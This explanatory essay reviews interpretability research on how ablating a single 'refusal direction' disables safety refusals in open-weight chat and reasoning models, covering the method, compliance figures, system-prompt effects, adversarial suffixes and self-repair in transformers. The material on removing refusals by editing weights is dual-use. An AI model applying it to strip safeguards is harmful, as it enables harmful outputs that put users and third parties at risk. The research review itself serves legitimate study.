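# Why removing a single direction disables refusal in chat models, and when such removals hold

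## Residual streams, directions and two kinds of ablation

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. When a model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, researchers can look for what produces the refusals by altering the model's internal state while it runs and checking whether the refusals stop. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with 13 open-weight chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found that refusal largely disappears when they erase one direction from the internal state, out of the thousands it has room for. This is surprising because disabling a single part of a language model often changes its output little. Later parts make up for some of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

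Removing a single direction may succeed where a seemingly larger deletion fails because the direction is erased at every layer, so later layers cannot restore it. A direction may also be a better target than a part of the model, or refusal may be an unusual behaviour that is easy to remove. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing exactly what each operation removes.

### The residual stream and the logits

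Almost all current chat models are transformers. A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still study because it is cheap to run, that list has 768 entries, as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) notes. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, which carry information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes an output, and adds that output to it. With x for the vector that enters a layer, and leaving some details aside:

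y = x + Attention(x)

next x = y + MLP(y)

The running vector is the residual stream, and anything that writes to it (a head, an MLP, a single neuron inside an MLP) is a component. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll the two equations to show that the stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the components have written to it so far. A researcher can therefore ask how much each component contributed.

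The stream differs from a bank balance in that what a component writes depends non-linearly on what it reads, so removing an early contribution changes the later ones. Layers also normalise the vector before they read it, roughly by dividing it by its size, so removing something from the stream makes what remains larger in the layer's input.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Up to normalisation, each logit is a weighted sum of the stream's entries, so a component that adds something to the stream also adds a definite amount to each logit. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, regard logits as the natural unit for measuring an intervention. By contrast, adding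 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting probability. A common measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus that of a rival. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of "Paris" minus "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in".

Studies of refusal mostly report a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. People care about this quantity, but it scores each request only as yes or no. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such measures can make one contributor appear responsible for the whole effect because it happens to push the model over a threshold. A jump in compliance from almost nothing to almost everything may therefore reflect a smaller underlying change.

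### What it means for a concept to be a direction

A direction is a vector of length one in the same space as the residual stream. The dot product r·x measures how far a stream vector x points along a direction r. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. If a concept corresponds to a direction, this number should rise or fall steadily with the presence of the concept, which is how *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the assumption. One vector can carry many concepts at once because it points along thousands of directions by different amounts.

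In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain why, in theory, there is no reason to expect individual entries of the vector to correspond to concepts. Every component reads from and writes to the stream through a matrix. Rotating the whole stream, and all those matrices to match, would produce entirely different entries but leave the model computing exactly the same function. The fifth entry is therefore no more likely to have a meaning than any other direction. In large trained models, however, a few entries take values up to 20 times larger than the rest. When Elhage and colleagues trained models whose stream used a rotated set of axes, the models learned as well as the ordinary one, and the outsized entries vanished from the stream. The researchers tentatively attribute these entries to the training algorithm, which adjusts each parameter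 separately and so favours the axes it works in.

The idea that concepts are directions is a loosely stated hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is a family of hypotheses, which differ over when two representations count as the same. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing is not necessarily the only structure that matters for refusal, or a complete account of it.

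### Removing a direction

To remove a direction r from a stream vector x, one subtracts the part of x that lies along r:

x' = x − r(r·x)

A two-dimensional example shows how directional ablation works. Let x = (3, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Then r·x = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The part of x along r is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), and subtracting it leaves x' = (1.44, −1.08). This vector has no component along r, since 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0, so repeating the subtraction would change nothing.

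This operation is called directional ablation. In two dimensions it is drastic because it flattens a plane into a line, but in GPT-2 small it would leave 767 of the 768 dimensions unchanged. Arditi and colleagues apply it at every layer and token position, which prevents the model from representing anything along r.

### Removing a component

Component ablation replaces the output of one component that writes to the residual stream. The replacement can be zero (zero ablation), the component's average output over some set of prompts (mean ablation), or its output on a different prompt (resample ablation). Suppose the vector (3, 1) above is the sum of (1, 2) from one attention head and (2, −1) from everything else. Suppose also that the head's average output is (1, 1) and its output on some other prompt is (0, 2). With these invented numbers, the interventions compare as follows.

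| Intervention | The head's write becomes | Resulting vector | Amount along r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| Mean ablation | (1, 1) | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| Resample ablation | (0, 2) | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Directional ablation | (1, 2), then the sum loses its part along r | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |

Ablating the head removes everything it writes to the residual stream, in every direction, but leaves what other parts of the model write along r. Directional ablation removes only the residual stream's value along r, whichever parts of the model wrote it. Neither is a larger or smaller version of the other. Directional ablation seems smaller only if we count the dimensions removed rather than the parts of the model affected.

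The effect of an ablation depends heavily on what replaces the component's output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not necessarily a component's neutral state. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) adds that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later components an input unlike any they received in training, and so disrupt ones that do matter. Resampling, which substitutes the component's output on another prompt, is less disruptive but detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the other prompt differs only in naming Joe Biden where the original names Angela Merkel, the test finds components that track which leader is named, but misses those that only register that the answer should be a country.

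Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways that ablating a component can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes the information the component carried. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model processes the prompt as if it were a different prompt, or one unlike any it has encountered. To isolate deletion, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They test this on GPT-2 small, which has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the least-damaging constant caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They argue that the remaining loss is all due to spoofing, which would mean that nearly nine tenths of the measured effect of zeroing a typical component comes from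 the false information that the zero inserts.

Crude ablation exaggerates a component's importance, so when zeroing a head changes little, the reason is not that the method is too gentle. But Li and Janson use "component" broadly enough to include a direction, and in that sense directional ablation is also a zero ablation, because it sets r·x to zero whatever the prompt. It might therefore suppress refusal partly by spoofing.

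### Finding a direction

The usual way to estimate a direction is difference-in-means. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. If the harmful prompts average (5, 5) and the harmless ones (2, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), the r of the earlier example. The doubt about spoofing applies here too, because the harmful average is 7 along r and the harmless average is 2, while directional ablation moves both to 0, which is below either. Experiments are needed to tell whether a real model processes such a value as "very harmless" or as something else.

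The direction can also be taken from the weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate the two sets, but a classifier may give weight to some entries only because they cancel noise in others. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a probe gives the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, while difference-in-means gives the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. The two directions can differ widely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes, across 25 tasks and two models, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Each probe was trained on different portions of the data, and the median cosine between its two least similar versions was 0.82 in one model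 and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 in both for difference-in-means. Difference-in-means also seems to work better for intervention. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, it classified about as accurately as other probes and had more causal influence on the model's output.

One weakness of the method is that it captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of prompts. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" could represent harm or danger instead, and that the name describes only what the direction does.

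Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find directions without labelled prompts. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of learned directions, using only a few at a time. Each unit, called an SAE feature, has its own direction, and researchers infer what it represents from the texts that activate it. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and researchers hope that SAE features will be more specific.

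### Necessity and sufficiency

A direction is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it causes the behaviour. Arditi and colleagues claim both for refusal. Ablating the direction stops models from refusing harmful requests, and adding the difference-in-means vector to the stream at one layer makes them refuse harmless ones. In the invented example, adding (3, 4) to the harmless average (2, 1) gives the harmful average (5, 5).

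Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how a component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, or the reverse. If a behaviour requires both A and B, removing either one stops it, but supplying only one does not restore it. If either A or B is enough, removing just one has no effect, even though each could produce the behaviour alone. Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, fit this second pattern. A null result from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component was not contributing, since a substitute may have replaced it. A successful ablation is more informative. If removing one direction stops refusal, then no route that avoids the direction was enough to sustain refusal, at least on the prompts tested. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that this qualification applies to every experiment of this type.

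### What it means for a removal to hold

The immediate effect of a removal is to stop a behaviour. The removal holds if the behaviour also stays absent on new prompts, through long outputs and after further training. A removal can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others.

The direction comes from a particular set of prompts and might work only on those. Arditi and colleagues therefore test it on harmful requests that were not used to find it (100 in the main experiment), but removing it could still have a different effect on requests written in a very different style.

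Because a model writes its answer one token at a time, it could also start to comply and then refuse. The same experiments cap each answer at 512 tokens, a few hundred words, so they don't test whether compliance lasts in longer answers. Theory offers little help with these. Barez and colleagues observe that most methods for tracing a model's internal computations explain the choice of one token, and that behaviour that spans many tokens remains hard to analyse.

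Further training is the hardest test of a removal because it changes the weights. A model that has lost refusal might relearn it, possibly along a different direction that the original subtraction does not affect. In their main experiments, Arditi and colleagues tested models after the removal without training them further, so the results show the immediate effect but not whether it would survive more training.

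## The experiments that found a refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in 13 models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3. Developers had trained the Gemma and Llama models to refuse using comparisons between better and worse answers, and the Qwen and Yi models by fine-tuning them on example answers. The direction appeared in both groups, which suggests that it isn't a quirk of one training method.

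For each model, the researchers estimated candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, a small sample for vectors with thousands of entries. They used 32 more of each kind to choose one direction. Then they removed it at every layer and token position while the model answered 100 new harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten areas, including fraud, disinformation and privacy.

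### Two scores for each answer

An answer that doesn't refuse can still be harmless, so the researchers scored refusal and safety separately. The refusal score checks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" anywhere in the answer. The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content. When asked to prove that the Earth is flat, one altered model explained that it is round, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Another opened with a stock refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Phrase-matching alone would misleadingly count the first answer as a success for the removal and the second as a failure.

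In Llama-3 8B, removing the direction cut the share of answers with a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe from 97% to 15%. The compliance rate after removal is thus 99% by the first measure and 85% by the second. At least 14 of the 100 answers had no refusal phrase but were still classified as safe. Such answers can be evasions, corrections or nonsense. Removing the direction also reduced refusals and led to harmful answers in the other models.

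The researchers also tested whether the removal only stops the model from producing the words of a refusal. They asked the altered Llama-3 8B to repeat the sentence the original model uses to refuse, and it did. They then showed it five requests and asked which it would reject. It named the same three as the original model, although its reasons made little sense. In this one example, at least, the altered model could still tell which requests a chat model is supposed to turn down.

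### Adding the direction to harmless requests

To test the converse, the researchers added the difference-in-means vector at a single layer while the models responded to 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks. Models that had previously answered such instructions now refused them. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous, and to list some verbs on the grounds that this would be "illegal and unethical".

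These excuses hint that the direction represents harm, since a model that calls yoga hazardous seems to have received a false signal of danger. This is weak evidence, because refusals in training data usually give such reasons, and a bare signal to decline might produce the same text. Base models, which haven't yet been trained to chat, provide better evidence. They don't refuse harmful requests, yet in the four that Arditi and colleagues examined, harmful prompts already produced activations that pointed strongly along the direction taken from the corresponding chat model, and harmless prompts did not. The researchers suggest that chat training connects this existing representation to refusal. If so, "harm direction" might be a better name than "refusal direction".

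Some strings of apparently meaningless text stop a model from refusing when a user appends them to a request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string lowered the stream's alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, partly by drawing the attention of the heads that write this direction away from the request. Random strings of the same length left the alignment high. This was one string in one model, but it links the direction to a failure of refusal that wasn't caused by editing the stream.

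Adding the direction induces refusal much more strongly in some models than in others. The paper measures this partly by the log-odds that the model's first token is one that opens its refusals, where zero means an even chance. On the 32 harmless prompts used to choose the direction, adding it raised the average log-odds to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B, or odds of more than 2,000 to 1, but only to 0.13 in Llama-3 70B. The direction counts as sufficient for refusal in both models, but only barely in the 70B model.

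### The system prompt

The chat templates that Arditi and colleagues list for these tests contain no system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. A second test, on 159 requests from the HarmBench collection, did include a system prompt. In that test, the researchers removed the direction by editing the model's weights, which has exactly the same effect on the stream, and a classifier judged whether each answer complied.

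| Model | Intact, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Removing the refusal direction from Llama-2 70B did not disable refusal when the model ran with its default system prompt. It still complied with fewer than 5% of the requests.

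The wording of the default system prompts does not seem to explain why Llama-2 and Qwen behave differently. Llama-2's prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. But when the researchers gave Llama-2's prompt to the altered Qwen models, compliance fell only slightly, from 79.2% to 75.5% in the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% in the 14B. They then tried 12 different system prompts on both 7B models. Compliance averaged 76.7% in Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and 30.0% in Llama-2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, so Llama-2's compliance depended heavily on the prompt. Arditi and colleagues tentatively conclude that Llama-2 may respond more to system-level instructions in general.

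Llama-2 with its system prompt can evidently refuse without using the direction. It may follow "avoid illegal content" through the same mechanism it uses to follow other instructions, such as "answer in French". The experiments didn't test this explanation, and the figures would look the same if the system prompt strengthened refusal in some other way.

How reliably removing the direction disables refusal depends on the model and its system prompt. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) write in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that the removal "reliably disables refusal" in ordinary chat models. That claim holds for the Qwen models under every system prompt tested. For the Llama-2 models, it holds only loosely without a system prompt, when between a fifth and two fifths of the requests still failed, and doesn't hold at all with the default system prompt.

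The altered models scored less than 1% lower on average on general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, with clear losses only in Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. All 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Perhaps this is because many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which a model may well answer differently once its refusal is removed.

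### Choosing one direction out of hundreds

Difference-in-means gives a separate vector for every layer and every token position between the end of the request and the start of the answer. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and at least five such positions, so it has at least 160 vectors. The 70B model has 80 layers and at least 400 vectors. Arditi and colleagues chose the vector whose removal most reduced refusal on 32 harmful prompts set aside for this selection. They considered only vectors that induced refusal when added and left answers to harmless prompts almost unchanged when removed. They also excluded the last layers, where a direction might act directly on words such as "I cannot".

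Any direction that passes these rules is bound to look necessary and sufficient for refusal, and fairly harmless to the rest of the model, on the prompts used to select it. The discovery is that at least one candidate passed in each of the 13 models, and that the selected direction also worked on new requests.

The selected direction needs to be tested on new requests because the best of several hundred candidates usually scores well partly by luck. If removing any candidate reduced refusal only a little, a few would still score well on 32 prompts by chance, and the selected one would then do worse on the next 100. In Llama-3 8B, removing the selected direction left one refusal in 100 new requests, with a standard error of about one percentage point. Luck in the selection can't explain an effect that large, but it could affect finer comparisons, such as whether the removal works slightly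 better in one model than in another.

Choosing the best candidate direction also limits what the paper's title can mean. Most of the other candidates might have much less effect on refusal, and a different method might find a direction that works as well or better. Success with one direction also doesn't show that refusal has only one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, reports separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof, describe their method as a set of heuristics that is probably not optimal, and leave open what the direction means. They also warn that the finding may not carry over to larger models or to proprietary ones. Outsiders cannot easily test proprietary models because the experiment requires access to a model's internal state.

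### Comparing it with random directions

Testing on new requests doesn't rule out the possibility that refusal is so fragile that erasing almost any direction at every layer would disrupt it. Erasing a random direction in the same way would test this, but Arditi and colleagues report no such test. Their benchmark results help a little, because a model that can still do mathematics has not suffered general damage, but refusal could be more fragile than mathematics.

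*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compares removing a fitted direction with removing a random one for a behaviour other than refusal, which it calls derailing, in a model with 80 layers. Removing the fitted direction at all 80 layers cut the number of derailed answers from 21 to 9 in one set of 50 and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction left 19 derailed answers in the first set and 23 in the second, though it changed the text of 42 and 44 answers respectively.

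Erasing a random direction is a weak control for erasing the refusal direction. In a residual stream with 768 entries, a random direction accounts for, on average, 1/768 of the vector's squared length, so erasing it usually disturbs the model little. Erasing the difference-in-means direction may disturb the model more, whatever it represents, because harmful and harmless prompts differ along it by construction. The refusal direction was also selected from hundreds of candidates, so a fairer control would be the best of several hundred random directions rather than a single random draw.

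*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) provides a partial control by also removing ten random directions from each model. It again measures an outcome other than refusal, in this case whether a model can tell that someone else wrote the opening of its answer. The researchers write that opening, later ask the model whether the answer was its own, and measure how much more often it claims untampered answers than tampered ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, removing the refusal direction brought this gap to within 1.4 percentage points of zero, which none of the ten random directions matched. In Gemma-3-27B, it left a gap of 2.4 points, compared with 14.7 to 19.9 for the random directions. In Qwen3-14B, however, a random direction closed the gap about as well as the refusal direction did, so the result in that model can't be attributed to the refusal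 direction specifically.

When researchers add a vector instead of erasing one, they can compare it with a random vector of the same length, so size can't explain a difference in effect. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this control for a direction that makes models decline questions that are ambiguous, unsafe or beyond their knowledge. Increasing the strength of the random vectors produced no systematic change, although the researchers ran this control only once. *EmoRSS* (2026) also finds that pushing the residual stream along or against a refusal direction changes refusal more than random controls do. The choice of direction clearly matters when researchers add a vector. Published controls for removal also suggest that the direction matters, but most of them measure outcomes other than refusal.

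### Newer models

Most of the models that Arditi and colleagues tested date from 2023 and early 2024. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) estimated a refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B from one set of prompts and found that removing it lowered refusal on another. They did this only to check the direction before using it for another purpose. They call their evidence about the direction in Qwen3-8B suggestive. That model seldom refused their questions, leaving only 67 refused items to analyse, and its activations barely aligned with the direction.

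Their main finding is that Llama-3.1-8B almost never refuses questions about hazardous subjects when they are posed as multiple choice with an instruction to reply with a single letter. It mostly refuses the same questions without this format. The format lowered the cosine between the model's internal state and the refusal direction from 0.11–0.12 to about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. An instruction about format can thus keep this cosine low without ablation. In Llama-2, a system prompt did roughly the opposite and sustained refusal after the direction was removed.

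*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) estimates one direction for refusals due to lack of knowledge and another for refusals for safety reasons. Adding either direction generally made models refuse requests they had previously accepted. The effect was large in Llama, moderate in Qwen and smaller in Gemma.

### Models that reason before they answer

An ordinary chat model has mostly settled on refusing or complying by the time it has written the first few words of its answer. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, in which it works through the request, and it could settle on either at any point in that text. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied four open-weight reasoning models. Two are small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The third, Qwen3-8B, also learned from a larger model. The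 fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules.

They first tested whether the chain of thought affects the outcome. For each of 2,446 prompts they generated five chains and then five answers from each chain, and scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Answers from different chains varied considerably more than answers from the same chain, which would not happen if the outcome were fixed before the reasoning began. In the DeepSeek model built on Llama, the average standard deviation was 0.212 across all answers to a prompt and 0.108 among answers from one chain. In GPT-OSS-20B the corresponding figures were 0.045 and 0.003, which means that a finished chain almost completely determines the answer. Among prompts where the outcome depended on the chain, the first sentence often determined it in the DeepSeek model, and two openings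 with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In GPT-OSS-20B the outcome became fixed more gradually.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then removed a refusal direction at every layer and position, as in the original experiments. They tried two directions, one estimated from the tokens at the end of the prompt and one from the chain of thought. The table shows the share of 487 held-out requests that each model refused, and the average compliance score after removal on the 24 requests that all four intact models always refuse.

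| Model | Refused before removal | Refused after, prompt / chain direction | Score after on the 24, prompt / chain direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% / 0.4% | 0.29 / 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% / 3.9% | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% / 7.5% | 0.60 / 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% / 3.5% | 0.56 / 0.52 |

The removal appears to work nearly as well as ever in the middle column, but about half the time in the last column for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Part of the difference comes from the requests, since the 24 are the ones that these models refuse most firmly. Another part comes from the counting. A request counts as refused only if its answers average below 0.4, so one that is refused on half of the attempts and fully answered on the other half doesn't count. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this distortion in measures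 that have a threshold. Qwen3-8B's scores on the 24 requests had a standard deviation of nearly 0.48 with the chain direction. The maximum for scores between 0 and 1 with that average is 0.5, so most answers must have been close to one extreme or the other.

After the prompt direction was removed from GPT-OSS-20B, 40% of its chains of thought on the 24 requests never finished, compared with 2.4% before. Some ran in loops or turned into gibberish. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored the unfinished chains as zero. Every chain that did finish led to a high score, which works out to an average of about 0.94. Compliance fell short mostly because the model's reasoning broke down, and very little because it refused.

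The result also depends on which tokens are used to compute the direction. In the DeepSeek model built on Llama, the direction from the prompt scored 0.29 and the one from the chain of thought scored 0.89, but in the DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the prompt direction did better. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, which Yamaguchi and colleagues take as a sign that more than one direction contributes to refusal.

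The researchers conclude that the removal is less reliable in reasoning models than in ordinary ones. This comparison is loose because the earlier experiments used different requests and scores, and the removal worked better on every reasoning model tested here than on Llama-2 70B with its default system prompt. The researchers also chose the layer for each direction using some of the held-out requests, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

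The damage to other abilities is a clearer difference. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested each of the four models on three hard benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning after removing the chain direction. Scores fell in 10 of the 12 cases, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. Refusal may share more of its mechanism with reasoning in these models, the chosen directions may include more that is unrelated to refusal, or a long chain of thought may give a small disturbance more steps in which to cause errors. Removing random directions would help distinguish these explanations, but Yamaguchi and colleagues report no such test.

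## How models compensate when a component is removed

Erasing one direction disables refusal in most of the chat models tested. But removing one attention head, or even a whole attention layer, often reduces a model's performance by much less than the removed part contributed. Researchers noticed this while checking their explanation of how a model performs a task unrelated to refusal.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

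In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

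Wang and colleagues traced most of this behavior to fewer than 30 of the model's 144 heads. Three of them, the name mover heads, carry out the last step. At the end of the sentence, they attend mainly to "Mary" because earlier heads reduce their attention to the repeated "John". They then write a vector into the residual stream that raises the logit for "Mary". Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

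To check that they had found every name mover, the researchers mean-ablated all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names. The averaged outputs still indicated that a name came next, but not which one. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 logits, though it should have collapsed if only these heads copied the name.

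When Wang and colleagues looked again for heads that acted directly on the logits, they found new ones. They picked the eight with the most influence and called them backup name mover heads. In the intact model, four of these closely resemble name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that, on more varied text, some of the eight also move names in the intact model.

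Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation was caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. This would favour a model that can tolerate missing parts.

### Measuring the repair

The 5% figure gives the loss that remained after the ablation. It doesn't give the share of the name movers' work that other heads replaced, which depends on how much the name movers were contributing in the first place. Rushing and Nanda use a measure that takes this into account. It starts from a component's direct effect, which is the amount that the component's own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, if one holds the final normalisation fixed. If nothing else in the model changed, removing the component would lower the logit by exactly its direct effect. Self-repair is the gap between that prediction and what happens:

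change in logit = −(direct effect) + self-repair

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2.0 logits, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6. Then −0.6 = −2.0 + 1.4, so later parts of the model have made up for 1.4 logits, or 70% of the head's direct effect. (The formula assumes that whatever replaces the head's output has no direct effect of its own. This is nearly true when the replacement comes from unrelated text.)

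The result can exceed 100%, which means that the model did better without a head that had been helping it. It can also be negative, when later components relied on the head and now work worse. The measure is a net total, so 1.4 logits of repair could be 1.8 of compensation minus 0.4 of damage. It also misses heads that work by passing information to other heads, because their direct effect is small however important they are.

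### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind. They removed more at a time, either the entire attention part or the entire MLP of one layer. The 1,209 prompts tested factual recall, with examples like "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball. They replaced the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn, a method called resample ablation, and tracked the logit of the answer that the intact model ranked first.

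In most layers and on most prompts, ablating a layer lowered the leading answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though later layers may also depend on its output. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention part of layer 18, and the attention part of layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer than before, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The late MLPs, which lower the leading answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

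Together, the attention and MLP responses restored about 70% of the lost logit after ablations in the middle layers, where they were strongest. Attention contributed more to the recovery after ablations in early layers. By layer 23, almost all of it came from the MLPs. The last layers have few layers after them that could respond.

DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components and so rewards a model that can compensate for them, but they didn't test this.

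### Single heads on ordinary text

Both experiments used narrow sets of prompts and removed a whole layer, which is a large change to a model. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated heads one at a time in models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, on text from The Pile, the large dataset used to train the Pythia models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and for Pythia-1B they did this across a million tokens. A head typically matters for only a few tokens, so they often focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. For many heads in the later layers, the model showed repair on average.

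Repair varies widely around these averages. In Pythia-410M, ablating the same head led to almost no repair on some tokens and to more than full repair on others. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relation between the size of that effect and the size of the loss. McGrath and colleagues had seen similar scatter with whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda expected it to disappear with smaller ablations, but it didn't. They reject any simple rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired". The 70% measured in Chinchilla is an average over some of its layers on one type of question.

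Ablation is still useful for finding the components that matter when the model partly compensates for their removal. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they would stand out even if compensation greatly reduced their measured effects. Comparisons between components of similar importance are less reliable, as Rushing and Nanda point out, because compensation may reduce one component's measured effect more than another's.

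### Where the repair comes from

Some of it is a by-product of normalisation. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the vector's length. A head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the vector longer. Removing that head shortens the vector, the scale falls to S', and everything left in the stream grows by the factor S/S'. For a head with nothing after it except the final normalisation, Rushing and Nanda's derivation comes to this, if the replacement output has no direct effect:

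change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × logit − (S/S') × direct effect

If, to use invented numbers, a logit is 10, the component's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S' is 1.02, removing the component changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. Normalisation therefore offsets 0.19 logits, or 38% of the direct effect, although no other component changed its output. The rescaling amplifies whichever answer the remaining components favour, even if it is wrong.

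The last layer of Pythia-160M allows a clean test because its attention and MLP run in parallel, so only the normalisation comes after a head there. Rushing and Nanda chose one such head because it shows the effect well. Its ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another head in this layer could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been increasing it. Across many layers and models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They capped each token's value between 0 and 100% because the uncapped values were too extreme to interpret, and they treat the estimate as a sign that the effect exists rather than a precise measurement.

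Another source of repair is erasure, in which a later neuron partly cancels what an earlier component wrote. Suppose the head with a direct effect of 2.0 logits is followed by a neuron that responds to the head's output by writing −1.4 to the same logit, so together they add 0.6. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit loses 2.0 and regains 1.4. This is the 70% repair of the earlier example, even though no component has taken over the head's function.

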